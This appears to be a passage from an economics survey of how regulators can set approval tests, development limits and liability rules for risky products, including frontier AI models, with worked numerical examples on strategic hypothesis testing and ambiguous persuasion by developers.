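If applying costs 10 and approval brings in revenue of 500, the upper bound on the probability that an approved product is worthless is 100% at a false-approval rate of 2%, 49% at a rate of 1%, and about 10% at a rate of 0.2%. A 2% rate deters a company that knows its product is worthless, but a company that is only 99% sure of this may still apply, because the small chance that the product is good can make applying profitable on average.

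Under maxmin, the regulator must keep the share of worthless products low enough that approval is worthwhile on average. In the release game, this means at most 6% of approved models may be dangerous. With the same cost and revenue as above, the false-approval rate would have to be about 0.12%, compared with the 2% that would be enough if every developer knew whether its model was dangerous.

Risk aversion makes companies more reluctant to apply. Suppose a company has a wealth of 20 and values every doubling of its wealth equally. The trial would cost half of what it owns, so if it knew its product was worthless, it would apply only if the false-approval rate were above about 18%. A company with the same attitude to risk and a wealth of 5,000 would apply at any rate above 2.1%. Risk aversion therefore gives the regulator little protection when a trial is cheap relative to the company's wealth.

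Shi and colleagues also apply their model to drugs. They assume that a trial costs $200 million, that the company has $5 billion, and that approval is worth $25 billion for an effective drug and $800 million for an ineffective one. When one trial with a strong result is enough for approval, at most 39% of approved drugs are ineffective if companies are indifferent to risk, and at most 23% if they are highly averse to it. A regulator could allow a looser test for risk-averse companies, but if it underestimates their risk aversion, it may set a test so strict that no company applies.

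### The critical p-value threshold

A regulator also has reason to worry about good products that never reach the market. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the regulator approves a product worse than the existing standard. A false negative occurs when a product at least as good as the standard does not win approval, either because it fails the test or because the company never applies.

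In the model, the company has a correct private belief about its product's effectiveness, and it decides whether to apply and how many people to include in the trial. The regulator knows only how effectiveness varies across companies. It approves a product if the p-value is no higher than a threshold τ. The p-value is the probability of getting results at least as good as those observed if the product were only as good as the existing standard.

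The critical p-value threshold is the one at which a product exactly as good as the standard would break even. Such a product passes with probability τ however large the trial is, so the company would choose the smallest trial allowed. If the fixed cost is c₀, each participant costs c and the minimum number of participants is n, the critical threshold is

(c₀ + cn)/R.

This value is again C/R, where C is the cost of the cheapest possible application. The two error rates behave differently above and below it.

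| Error | Below the critical threshold | Above the critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | None, because companies with worse products do not apply | Increase or stay the same as the test becomes looser |
| False negatives | Decrease or stay the same as the test becomes looser | Decrease or stay the same as the test becomes looser |

Below the critical threshold, making the test stricter prevents no bad approvals and may exclude good products, so the best threshold is never below it, however the regulator weighs false positives against false negatives. A regulator who considers false positives much worse should stay close to the critical threshold, while one more concerned about false negatives may set a higher, looser threshold. A looser test can also lead companies to run smaller trials, which makes good products more likely to fail, but Hossain and colleagues prove that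 this effect never outweighs the benefit of an easier test.

A regulator who looks only at applications might conclude that loosening the test has made matters worse when it has helped. Below the critical threshold, a looser test can attract many products that are only slightly better than the standard and often fail. The failure rate among good products that apply can then rise, even though the share of all good products that win approval does not fall.

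Hossain and colleagues compare the model with public estimates for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines. The median fixed costs are about $648 million, $141 million and $886 million. In each category, the critical threshold for a product with about the median revenue is close to the customary 0.05. For a cancer drug earning about $5 billion, it is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the customary threshold may discourage companies from seeking approval for effective drugs with small markets. The estimates are rough, and the closeness to 0.05 does not show that companies with bad drugs refrain from seeking approval.

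The drug analyses also count different costs. Hossain and colleagues include research and development, while Bates and colleagues count only the final trials. For a drug worth $10 billion, the median fixed cost of a cancer drug implies a critical threshold of at least 6.5%, but a cost of $50 million implies only 0.5%. The higher figure is appropriate if a company knows its product is bad before developing it. If the company finds out when only the trial remains, development costs no longer affect its decision and the lower figure applies.

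### Menus of tests

Applicants differ in how confident they are, so a single test may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) has the regulator offer a menu of tests, each paired with a cost of applying and a reward for passing, from which applicants choose the option they prefer.

Suppose approval is worth 100. A strict test costs 10 and passes 1% of worthless products and 50% of effective ones. A lenient test costs 30 and passes 10% of worthless products and 80% of effective ones. The table shows the expected profit of two companies, one fairly confident that its product works and one doubtful.

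| Company's probability that its product is worthless | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −6.0 |

The confident company pays extra for the lenient test and the doubtful one chooses the strict test, as they would at any extra charge between 13.2 and 25.8. If the doubtful company took the lenient test, a third of its approvals would be false. The confident company's effective products would pass the strict test only half the time.

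Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator who controls the tests, costs and rewards can do as well as one who knows every company's private probability. The extra financial cost over offering a single contract can be as small as the regulator likes. When the market sets the reward, as it does for drugs, the menu works only as long as loosening the test helps effective products more than worthless ones. Past that point, doubtful companies would pay more for leniency than confident ones.

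The regulator must also know how often effective products pass each test to design the menu. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) studies a related problem in which the applicant lacks information about some factors that affect the results. AI developers may have the same problem, since they can be unsure how well they have elicited a model's abilities.

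### What changes when the product is an AI model

The participation condition also applies to AI developers, who will seek unrestricted release if the expected gain exceeds the cost of applying. Here R is the extra value of unrestricted release, because a developer whose model fails the test can often still release it with safeguards. As R grows, the same test deters developers less.

Frontier developers have usually built the model before its final evaluation. Suppose training costs $1 billion, evaluation costs $10 million and approval is worth $5 billion. If the developer knew before training that the model would be dangerous, a false-approval rate of up to about 20% would deter it from going ahead. Once the model exists, the developer would save only the cost of evaluation by not applying, so the rate would have to be at most 0.2% to deter it.

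The regulator could correct for this by charging for applications. Shi and colleagues mention that the FDA could require a down payment or further trials. With a false-approval rate of 5%, applying would have to cost $250 million in the example to deter developers with unsafe models. A developer with a safe model that passes 80% of the time would still apply, since it expects to earn $4 billion before the charge. The charge would have to depend on the value of approval, or it would exclude smaller developers with safe models.

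The null hypothesis also has to differ from the one in a drug trial, which is that the drug does not work. A regulator concerned about dangerous capabilities has to presume that the model is above the threshold and approve it only if the evidence rejects this. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues instead tested whether models made any difference to novices' success. If a finding of no significant difference were enough for approval, a developer would gain from running a small, noisy trial. If the null hypothesis were that models at least double novices' success, such a trial would not justify approval, and the developer would have a reason to pay for a larger one.

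Elicitation is harder to fit into these approval models because Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant takes no hidden action that affects the results. A developer can make a dangerous model look safe through poor elicitation, whereas a drug company can't make a placebo look effective by putting less effort into an honest trial. Suppose a dangerous model passes 5% of the time after thorough elicitation and 50% of the time after poor elicitation. To deter dangerous models, a regulator that can't tell which took place must assume the 50% rate, so if applying costs 10, it can allow a profit of only 20 instead of 200. If poor elicitation guaranteed a pass, the regulator would have to cap the profit at the cost of applying, and developers with safe models would stay away too. The regulator therefore needs to control the elicitation or check its quality independently.

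A regulator could offer a menu of evaluations with different fees, so that a developer confident in its model's safety could pay more for a less demanding one. The regulator would need to know how often safe and dangerous models pass each evaluation to design this menu, and published results do not yet show that.

The drug models also assume that effective products earn at least as much as worthless ones. This helps the regulator, because companies with doubtful products have less to gain from approval. The reverse may be true for AI, because the abilities that make a model dangerous can also make it more valuable to legitimate customers. Suppose approval is worth 1,000 for a dangerous model and 500 for a safe one, and applying costs 10. Applying with a dangerous model is then profitable if the false-approval rate is above 1%. If approval were worth only 500 for a dangerous model too, the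 threshold would be 2%.

A dangerous model can harm people who never use it and still be useful to its customers, whereas an ineffective drug mainly harms the people who take it and may lose sales when doctors and insurers notice. If developers know whether their models are dangerous, a test that satisfies the participation condition keeps the dangerous ones out, however large the possible harm. If they are unsure, the test must be stricter when the possible harm is greater. Suppose wrongly approving a model is 1,000 times as bad as rightly approving one is good. With a cost of 10 and revenue of 500, the bound in Shi and colleagues' 2024 paper would require a false-approval rate of about 0.002%. To verify this rate directly, an evaluator would need to test tens of thousands of models known to be dangerous.

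Liability for damage could reduce the reward for releasing a dangerous model. A developer that expects to earn 500 from approval and pay 400 in damages values approval at 100, so a false-approval rate of 10% would deter it if applying costs 10. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent for the largest harms.

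## Limits on development when the regulator does not know what the developer will learn

An approval test usually comes after the developer has built the model. A regulator could act earlier and limit how far development goes, but it would have to set the limit without knowing what the developer will discover. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo work out which rule gives the best guarantee to a regulator without this knowledge. They write about new technologies in general and use AI as a leading example.

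### The model

A single number, the level, describes how far the developer has taken the technology. It could stand for research, training or deployment, and the developer can't reverse it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. Society gains from a higher level if it is beneficial and loses if it is harmful. The steps are:

1. The regulator announces a rule, which sets the tax for stopping at each level. An infinite tax is a ban. The tax can depend on what the regulator has learned by then.
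2. The developer decides whether to take part. If it declines, nobody gains or loses anything.
3. The developer raises the level, and both sides learn as it rises. The developer sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more.
4. The developer stops when it likes and pays the tax.

The developer is less averse to risk than society. Formally, its payoff is an increasing convex function of society's payoff. This covers developers that bear only part of the harm, capture an outsized share of the gains, or are racing competitors.

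The regulator starts with one probability that the technology is harmful. Its ambiguity is about the developer, whereas in the release game it was about the probability itself. Let F be the process by which the developer learns, and ℓ the level at which it stops under rule φ. The regulator solves

max over φ of [min over F of E(society's payoff at ℓ)].

In a stricter version, the minimum also runs over all the preferences the developer might have.

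### How a little learning does harm

Suppose the technology is harmful with probability 0.2, and the developer bears half of any harm. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.

| Level | Beneficial: society and developer | Harmful: society | Harmful: developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | 20 | −110 | −55 |
| 3 | 30 | −1,110 | −555 |

If nobody learns anything, level 1 is best for both society and the developer. Society's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the developer's is 7. Neither would gain from moving to level 2, so there seems to be nothing to regulate.

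Suppose the developer now runs a private test at level 1 that catches one harmful technology in five and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability of harm from 0.2 to 1/6. At level 2, the developer would gain 10 with probability 5/6 and lose 50 with probability 1/6, so it would break even, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that it then goes ahead. If the technology is harmful, society loses 100, twice as much as the developer. Society's expected payoff therefore drops from 6 to −2, even though the developer has correctly updated its estimate of the risk and acted sensibly on it.

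The same thing can happen again at level 2. A test that catches nine in ten of the remaining harmful technologies is just accurate enough for the developer to proceed to level 3, and society's expected payoff falls by another 8, to −10. By then the developer is 98% sure that the technology is beneficial. If every further step brings ten times as much harm as the one before, each can reduce society's expected payoff by another 8.

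Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for a learning process in which bad news arrives just often enough that its absence keeps the developer willing to continue. They prove that this is the worst learning process under any rule that leaves the developer less risk-averse than society. The developer always develops a beneficial technology fully, and takes a harmful one as far as the developer's own incentives allow. If the regulator doesn't know the developer's preferences either, and the possible harm grows without bound relative to the possible benefit, any rule without a hard limit on development can be arbitrarily bad.

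Small differences in risk aversion can matter. In one example, consumption grows exponentially with the technology's level if the technology is beneficial and shrinks at the same rate if it is harmful. Society's coefficient of risk aversion is 2, a standard value. If the developer's is 1.6, society's worst-case payoff settles at about −3 as the highest possible level rises. If the developer's is 1.4, the worst-case payoff falls without limit.

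Weak optimism is a realistic worry only if harms are rare and large, so that the absence of disaster is mildly reassuring. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this describes AI, and they point to scientists at the frontier who voice serious concerns but continue their work. That behaviour is consistent with weak optimism, but the scientists may also continue because they are in a race or because they sincerely believe that careful developers should stay in front.

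### No tax up to a hard limit

Under the best rule, the developer pays no tax up to a limit and may not go past it. The limit is the level the regulator would choose if it controlled development itself and had only its own information, which is level 1 in the example.

No rule can guarantee society more than 6, because the developer might learn nothing that the regulator doesn't know, and then no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice, which is worth 6. The limit guarantees 6 because extra learning below the limit can only help society. In the example, the developer gives up before level 1 only if it thinks the probability of harm is above 2/3, while society would want to give up at anything above 1/2. So whenever the developer stops early, society would agree if it knew what the developer knows. With a perfect test before work begins, society would get 8 instead of 6.

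A tax below the limit would end this agreement. If the developer paid a tax of 5 per level, it would give up on level 1 when the probability of harm was above 1/3. At a probability of 0.4 it would therefore stop, although continuing would be worth 2 to society.

The same tax is also a poor replacement for the limit. It gives roughly the right incentive at level 2 if the developer bears half the harm. If the developer bears only a quarter, a private test that catches a third of harmful technologies is enough for it to move to level 2, and society loses 5.3 on average. A tax of 10 or more on that step would always deter the developer, but it would then have the same effect as a limit.

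A subsidy fails in a different way. If the regulator paid 2 for reaching level 1, it would still guarantee 6, but the developer would continue until the probability of harm exceeded 0.8. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that every other rule with the same guarantee, except some whose tax repeatedly rises and falls, does no better than the untaxed limit in any case and does worse in some. They connect this to a complaint that financial regulators came to promote the firms in their own trial schemes.

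If the developer at level 1 ran a perfect test and found the technology beneficial, society would want it to continue, but the limit would forbid it. The regulator can't tell this developer from a weakly optimistic one. Asking the developer what it found doesn't raise the regulator's guarantee, and neither does choosing the rule at random.

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the regulator gives up little by imposing a limit. When the regulator learns quickly, it soon moves the limit to the right place. When it learns slowly, the alternatives to a limit risk disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that even a regulator who maximises expected utility imposes a limit if its beliefs about developers are spread widely enough. The argument is weaker if the regulator has good reason to think that developers test well, and Koh and Sanguanmoo say that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to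 policy. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where the regulator doesn't know how demand for a product relates to the harm it does to others. There, a ceiling on quantity gives the best guarantee for harmful products. But if the regulator knows whether the heaviest users do more or less harm than others, a uniform tax can be best.

### When the limit should move

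The limit in the example stays at level 1 only while the regulator learns nothing. Suppose the regulator runs its own test at level 1, and the test catches 75% of harmful technologies. After a clean result it should allow level 2, which raises the guarantee from 6 to 9. The regulator's test would have to catch at least 60% to justify allowing level 2, whereas the developer was ready to go ahead after a test that caught 20%.

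Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator knows how informative its tests are, but AI evaluators often don't know this. If the regulator knows only that its test catches between 50% and 90% of harmful technologies, and it applies maxmin to that range as well, it must assume 50%. Level 2 would then lose 2 on average, so the limit stays where it is even after a clean result. This gives the developer a reason to want better tests, as in the release game.

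Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a developer facing a moving limit can't get better terms by halting and waiting. If the developer stops early, the regulator infers that stopping was right and has no reason to offer more. If the developer reaches the limit, the regulator still can't rule out that the developer is only weakly optimistic. The regulator therefore doesn't need the power to bind itself, unlike one that announces a cut-off it will later be tempted to relax. Among rules that give the best guarantee whatever the developer learns or wants, only the untaxed limit works without that power, at least when the number of levels is finite.

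In a follow-up paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let the regulator and the developer learn both by raising the level of development and by waiting at the current level. Waiting delays the benefits, but some side effects appear only after months of use. The regulator then gets the best guarantee by setting a cap for each date and adjusting it as it learns. A developer that has gone slowly may catch up later, because the cap applies to the level reached and not to the size of each step. The same rule works if waiting also gives people time to develop safeguards, which was the purpose of some of OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

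Koh and Sanguanmoo call their rule an adaptive sandbox, but the regulatory sandboxes in the EU's AI Act don't cap what a company may do outside them. They let companies develop and test AI systems under supervision for a limited time. The European Commission was still settling the details in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Clinical drug trials are closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, since the number of patients grows only as the evidence improves.

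### Making the developer pay afterwards

Under liability, the regulator does not have to set a limit in advance. The developer decides how far to go and pays if harm follows. If it paid for all the harm, its interests would match society's. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) studies the case where the developer can't pay for all of it.

A firm has a product that may be dangerous and a private opinion of how likely that is. It can investigate before deciding whether to launch, and each day of investigation costs money. The investigation produces a noisy signal that drifts up if the product is dangerous and down if it is safe. The firm launches if the signal falls to a lower cut-off and abandons the product if it rises to an upper one. A dangerous product causes damage if launched. The regulator can impose a penalty only after the damage occurs, and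 the penalty is capped below the damage. The regulator also sees how strong the firm's evidence was at launch.

With no penalty, the firm launches at once. A flat penalty at the ceiling makes it investigate, but it always launches on weaker evidence than society would want. Poggi and Strulovici prove this under the condition

ceiling / firm's profit < damage / social benefit.

It can hold even when society gains more from the launch than the firm does.

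A simplified version with invented numbers shows the sizes involved. The product is dangerous with probability 0.2. Each month of investigation costs 1 and has a 50% chance of detecting the danger if the product is dangerous, and it never flags a safe product. A launch brings the firm 10 and society 20. The damage from a dangerous product is 1,000, and the ceiling is 100.

| Penalty | Months of investigation | Chance that a launched product is dangerous | Society's expected payoff |
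|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | −180 |
| Always 100 | 4 | 1.5% | 0.2 |
| 100, or 60 after five clean months | 5 | 0.8% | 5.5 |
| (Best for society) | 7 | 0.2% | 8.5 |

After four clean months, a fifth month would cost the firm 0.81 on average and save it only 0.56. It would save society about ten times what it saves the firm.

The third row uses a remedy from Poggi and Strulovici, in which the penalty is lower when the firm has stronger evidence at launch. This rewards the firm for investigating longer. They prove that a schedule of this kind can bring about any stricter launch standards, as long as the standards are stricter for firms with more suspect products. The regulator can publish the schedule without first asking the firm how risky it thinks the product is. Even under the flat penalty, firms that think their products are riskier investigate longer. In the example, a firm that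 starts from a probability of 0.4 takes five months instead of four.

To make the firm investigate for six months, the penalty for harm would have to be −148, which means paying the firm 148 if its product does harm. For the ideal seven months, the payment would be 820. After so many months without bad news, the firm hardly expects harm, so only a very large payment in that event affects its decision. Poggi and Strulovici allow negative penalties, but a legislature would probably not agree to pay a company after a disaster.

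Liability can also distort what a firm chooses to find out. Frances Xu Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* studies harm that nobody could have discovered before the first customers suffered it. A seller that must pay for such harm may test secretly so it can withdraw or repair the product before the public notices. It may also test too little because it fears that a whistle-blower will reveal a bad result. A penalty that depends on the firm's evidence has a similar weakness if the firm can hide its worst results.

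### Applying the two rules to frontier AI

A regulator can enforce a hard limit only on something it can measure. Training computation is the obvious candidate, but better training methods and scaffolding can make a model more capable without more training computation. Measured capability is more closely related to the danger, but tests tend to understate capability. In the earlier example, suppose that a developer can reach level 2 while the tests still show level 1. If it bears less than 40% of the harm, it will develop to level 2 without learning anything, and society's expected payoff will be −6 instead of 6. The regulator would have to set a lower limit to allow for this, and would lose some of the benefit. It could also limit several things at once, such as computation and the number of users. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their result to that case, but only for a regulator that doesn't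 learn.

Any measure of development has to include work inside the company, because a limit on release alone would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The theory assumes that development is irreversible, which fits a model whose weights are public. But a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, so a looser limit than the theory implies may be justified for some steps.

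The main model has one developer. In an appendix, Koh and Sanguanmoo add a race in which each firm keeps the benefits of its own level, but whether a disaster happens depends on the highest level any firm reaches, and a disaster hurts them all. Every firm then stops where the one with the most to gain would stop, so the regulator can treat the industry as a single eager developer. This requires that the firms share everything they learn, which competing laboratories don't, and that they all face the same rule. If one firm in the example must stop at level 1 and another is free to reach level 2, the first firm loses the benefits of going further and the danger stays the same. A company's own safety policy has this weakness, and so does a national rule when a rival works abroad.

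Liability works better in this respect, because one firm's penalty doesn't depend on what its rivals do. But it relies on the firm being able to pay. The economist Xinyu Hou recounts the case of Manville, an American asbestos producer that had concealed the dangers of its products for decades. It faced more than 16,500 lawsuits by 1982 and filed for bankruptcy protection, and its shareholders owed nothing personally. An AI developer's market value is a poor guide to what it could pay, since a disaster would probably destroy much of that value.

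If the damage in the liability example were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the firm should investigate for 11 months. It would still stop after four, because the ceiling on its liability would keep its own loss the same. Raising the ceiling would make the firm investigate for longer, but it could also discourage useful work. *Limited liability and investment* (Hou, 2021) shows that full liability can stop worthwhile projects when a firm's work benefits others, as an AI developer's may well do.

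Koh and Sanguanmoo add an objection to liability that applies even to a firm with unlimited funds. A court can penalise a developer for a harmful technology only after the harm occurs, so somebody must first develop the technology far enough to cause it. A hard limit can stop development before that point, whatever the developer's wealth. But the regulator must be able to measure the level of development and apply the limit to every developer that could exceed it, and neither is yet possible for frontier AI.

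## Developers who choose how vague their evidence is

A developer that runs its own evaluations decides what kind of evidence to produce and how much. It can choose a test that dangerous models sometimes pass, and it can leave the evaluator unsure how often they do. Economists study both choices as problems of persuasion, in which a sender designs a test and a receiver acts on the result. Their examples come from medicine, banking and politics, and none of the papers discussed here models AI evaluation. This section treats the developer as the sender and the evaluator as the receiver by analogy, and the AI examples below use invented numbers.

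### A test designed by the party that wants to pass

The standard model comes from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A sender and a receiver start with the same prior. The sender chooses a test, including which errors it makes and how often, and commits to reporting the result truthfully, whatever it is. The receiver knows the test's error rates, updates by Bayes' rule, and then takes the action it prefers.

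Suppose the prior probability that a model is above the capability threshold, and so dangerous, is 0.3. The evaluator gains 10 from approving a harmless model, loses 90 from approving a dangerous one, and gets 0 from refusing. It therefore approves only if it believes the probability of danger is at most 0.1. Without a test, that probability stays at 0.3, so the evaluator refuses.

| Test | Harmless models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of approval | Evaluator's expected payoff |
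|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 7 |
| Developer's best test | 100% | 26% | 0.78 | 0 |

The developer wants as many models as possible to pass without the posterior rising above 0.1. If a share x of dangerous models pass, this requires

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x) ≤ 0.1,

so x can be at most 7/27, or about 26%. No other design does better, because the posteriors must average to the prior. If q is the chance of approval, the posterior is at most 0.1 after approval and at most 1 after refusal. Hence 0.3 ≤ 0.1q + (1 − q), and q is at most 7/9, or about 0.78.

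The evaluator is not deceived. It knows that one in ten of the models it approves is dangerous, and approving them is just barely acceptable to it. But it gains nothing from the test, while a perfect test would have been worth 7. (Ties go to the sender in these models. A small change to the test would break them at little cost.)

### Leaving the receiver unsure how to read the result

In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) let the sender use an ambiguous test, which is a set of possible tests where neither side knows which one will produce the result. They imagine a third party choosing the test by drawing a ball from an Ellsberg urn. They suggest that in practice a company could report data but stay vague about how it generated them.

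Their main example is a drug company that wants doctors to prescribe its branded drug instead of a cheap generic. The following numbers fit their assumptions. The branded drug is worth 6 to the doctor after subtracting its price. The generic is worth 10 if it is effective and 0 if it isn't, and the doctor thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it is ineffective. Without more evidence, she prescribes the generic, which is worth 8 on average. She would switch if her estimate of that probability rose to 0.4. If the company uses a test with known error rates, it can persuade her to switch at most half the time.

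With an ambiguous test, it can persuade the doctor every time. Suppose a study establishes whether the generic works and reports either "A" or "B", but the doctor doesn't know which letter means that the generic is ineffective. In this model, an ambiguity-averse receiver treats each of the two possible codes as a separate test and applies Bayes' rule to each, as with the members of a credal set. Whichever letter she sees, the generic is certainly ineffective under one code and certainly effective under the other. Her probability of 0.2 has widened to the whole range from 0 to 1, which is an extreme case of dilation. Under maxmin, the generic is now worth 0 and the branded drug is still worth 6, so she prescribes the branded drug.

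The sender in this model applies maxmin too, so it might dislike the ambiguity it creates. Beauchêne and colleagues show that it can protect itself with "synonyms", different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of posteriors. Suppose the company prefers test S to test T but needs the doctor to be unsure which one it ran. It prepares two wordings for every result. Under one procedure, it almost always runs S and reports in the first wording, and occasionally runs T and reports in the second. The other procedure swaps the wordings. Under either procedure, the company nearly always gets the payoff from S, but the doctor sees a wording that could have come from either test. In one of their examples, with three drugs, an ambiguous test raises the company's payoff from 1/2 to 2/3.

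### Vagueness favours the option with a certain payoff

The drug company succeeds because the doctor knows the value of the branded drug and chooses it when the evidence is ambiguous. In the approval example, refusal is the option with a certain payoff, so ambiguity hurts the developer by making refusal more likely.

Suppose every harmless model passes the test, but the evaluator knows only that dangerous models pass between 5% and 50% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous lies between 0.02 and 0.18. A maxmin evaluator acts on 0.18 and refuses approval. If the developer could show that the true rate was 5%, it would win approval with probability about 0.72.

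More elaborate kinds of vagueness don't help either. A maxmin evaluator who judges each result as it arrives approves only if the posterior is at most 0.1 under every test that might have produced it. The limit derived above then applies to each of those tests, so the chance of approval cannot exceed 0.78 under any of them. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for receivers who follow the smooth ambiguity rule. In a class of games that includes this one, a sender gains nothing from ambiguity if the receiver judges each result separately and the receiver's option with a certain payoff is the one the sender likes least. If a different option has the certain payoff and the receiver is averse enough to ambiguity, the sender gains.

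Whether vagueness helps the developer can therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the model is already on sale and the regulator has to justify a restriction. Leaving the model alone is worth 0 to the regulator whether the model is dangerous or harmless, while a restriction is worth 40 if it is dangerous and −10 if it is harmless. The regulator restricts the model when the probability of danger is above 0.2, so it would do so at a prior of 0.3. With a test of known error rates, the developer can avoid the restriction with probability at most 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. With a test whose code nobody knows, a restriction might be worth −10 after either result, so a maxmin regulator who judges each result separately always leaves the model alone.

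These payoffs could describe an agency that must defend its restrictions in court but isn't held responsible for harm it fails to prevent. In the precautionary decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI, unclear evidence led to more safeguards instead, so the developers had little reason to make the evidence unclear on purpose.

### Plans that do not survive the result

The doctor's choice is odd because she could have predicted it. Before the study, she can list her possible plans and calculate the average value of each under either code.

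| Plan | If A means "ineffective" | If B means "ineffective" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the generic | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Always the branded drug | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Branded after A, generic after B | 9.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Generic after A, branded after B | 4.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 |

Under maxmin, her best plan before the study is to prescribe the generic whichever letter she sees. Yet once she sees either letter, she prescribes the branded drug. Economists call her dynamically inconsistent, because her preference after seeing the evidence conflicts with the plan she preferred before. When she sees A, she fears the code in which A is bad news, and when she sees B, she fears the other code. When she compares whole plans, she takes into account that no single code makes both letters bad news. By the standard she applied before the study, the study lowers her payoff from 8 to 6, so she would have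 done better to ignore it.

Inconsistency can also arise when the evidence rules out the case a person feared most. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) describes a player who must choose between actions M and N. The player is sure that event R has a probability of at least 1 − ε (0.98 if ε is 0.02), but doesn't know how the rest is divided among R, L and O.

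| Action | R | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 101 | 0 | −1 |
| N | 100 | 101 | −1 |

Before any news arrives, the worst case puts the doubtful 2% on O. The choice of action makes no difference there, so the player plans on M, which is better under R. Then the player learns that O has not happened. The worst case for M now puts the 2% on L, where M pays nothing. M guarantees 98.98 and N guarantees 100, so the player gives up M. (The very best choice is a lottery that picks M about 1% of the time.)

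An evaluator might behave the same way. Before a test, it may worry most about a possibility that its decision would not affect. If the test rules this out, the evaluator then worries most about a possibility that does depend on its decision, and it may abandon a policy it announced in good faith.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's method restores consistency by enlarging the original set of beliefs until it contains every combination of what the evidence might mean. Such a set is called rectangular. Marieke Pahlke's *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) shows that with rectangular beliefs the receivers in Beauchêne and colleagues' model are consistent. But in the drug example, the doctor would have to allow from the start that A and B might both mean "ineffective". She would then have to allow that the generic might be certain to fail, although she began with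 a probability of 0.2. Her earlier decision changes to match her later one, and she still always prescribes the branded drug. Aryal and Stauber add that the method can't work in every game. If two players hold the same beliefs about a third and treat their opponents' choices as independent, a set that is rectangular for one of them may not be rectangular for the other.

### When the receiver keeps to its plan

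The alternative is to keep the original beliefs and have the receiver carry out the plan that was best before the evidence arrived. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng 2021) shows that the sender's gain then disappears if both sides use maxmin. Cheng and colleagues replace maxmin with the smooth ambiguity rule, and *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng 2025) lets both sides start from a set of priors. These different assumptions lead to different conclusions.

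| Paper | Receiver | Sender | Can ambiguity help the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchêne and colleagues | Maxmin, judges each result separately | Maxmin | Yes, in some games |
| Cheng, main theorem | Maxmin, follows its best plan | Maxmin | Never |
| Cheng, exception | Maxmin, follows its best plan | Alpha-maxmin with α below 1 | Yes, in some games |
| Cheng and colleagues, two options | Smooth rule, follows its best plan | Smooth rule, neutral or averse to ambiguity | Never |
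| Cheng and colleagues, three or more options | Smooth rule, averse to ambiguity, follows its best plan | Smooth rule, not too averse to ambiguity | Yes, in many games |
| Cheng, set of priors | Maxmin, follows its best plan | Maxmin, with the same priors | Never with two states and two options, otherwise unknown |

The proof of Cheng's main theorem is short:

1. The receiver chooses the plan with the highest worst-case payoff over the set of possible tests.
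2. By the minimax theorem, that plan is also a best response to one particular test in the set, or to a mixture of several.
3. The sender judges its own payoff by the worst test in the set, so it expects no more than that particular test would give it.
4. It could therefore have announced that test openly and done at least as well.

In the drug example, the particular test is an even mixture of the two codes, so the doctor learns nothing from it. She keeps prescribing the generic and the company gets nothing, whereas an open test would have persuaded her half the time.

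Dynamic consistency matters because step 1 assumes the receiver chooses whole plans. A receiver who judges each letter separately isn't responding to any one test. The sender's maxmin rule matters in step 3. A later version of the paper, *Ambiguous Persuasion: An Ex-Ante Formulation*, reports that the theorem still holds if the receiver has other uncertainty-averse preferences, but not if the sender doesn't use maxmin.

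#### A sender that minds ambiguity less

To see how the exception works, suppose an evaluator has three options.

| Option | Evaluator's payoff, harmless model | Evaluator's payoff, dangerous model | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 10 | −40 | 10 |
| Vetted customers only | 6 | −4 | 6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator allows unrestricted release if the probability of danger is at most 0.1, allows release only to vetted customers if it is above 0.1 and up to 0.6, and refuses release if it is higher. The prior probability of danger is again 0.3. Under the developer's best open test, 77% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones get a recommendation for unrestricted release, and the rest get one for release to vetted customers. The probability of danger is exactly 0.1 after the first recommendation and 0.6 after the second, so the evaluator follows both.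 The developer's expected payoff is 8.4 and the evaluator's is 3.

The developer and the evaluator would both do better with a perfect test if the evaluator kept following the recommendations. The evaluator would approve harmless models for unrestricted release and dangerous ones for vetted customers only. The developer would then expect 8.8 and the evaluator 5.8. But an evaluator who knew the test was perfect would refuse every dangerous model, and the developer would get only 7.

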